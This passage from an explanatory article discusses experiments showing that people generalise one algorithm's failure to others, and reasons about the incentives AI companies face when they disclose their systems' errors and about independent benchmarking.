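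In another experiment, participants still rated the second algorithm as more likely to fail than the second person (5.44 against 4.77) after reading that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate on average. Knowing more about AI made no difference either. But when people read that a human would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help, the rating was 4.30, about the same as for a person working alone.

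The generalisation could also affect what people do. Participants who read about an algorithm's failure said they would be less likely to apply for benefits if their own state used one, compared with those who read about a person's failure. These were stated intentions, and most participants didn't need the benefits at the time. Generalising can also be reasonable, since a failure in one state is a good reason to worry about another that bought the same software.

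None of the experiments involved a published accuracy record, so any lesson for publishers is an inference. Suppose a company discloses its AI system's errors, which lowers readers' opinion of that system by *x* and their opinion of competitors' systems by *kx*. The company's disadvantage relative to its competitors is then *x*(1 − *k*). If readers think all AI systems are alike, *k* is close to 1 and the disadvantage is small, but people may stop using AI systems altogether. The company would also suffer when a competitor's hidden errors became public, however good its own record was.

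The company could respond by stressing that AI systems differ. This should protect it from other companies' failures, but it would also take all the damage from its own disclosures, so it is worthwhile only if the company's record is better than readers expect. Longoni and colleagues also found that people generalized failures less from one brand to another than from one algorithm to another (4.21 against 5.14), so it may help to name the company responsible when reporting a failure instead of blaming "an algorithm".

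Even then, readers can't tell how a company that discloses its errors compares with competitors that don't, and they may overrate those competitors, as people in the 2015 study overrated themselves after seeing only the model's misses. Asking companies to publish their own figures doesn't solve this if some refuse or use different tests. An independent tester can ask every model it can access the same questions, as Artificial Analysis did with 86 models when it launched the current version of its test. A company that discloses its errors then no longer looks worse just because its competitors haven't disclosed theirs.
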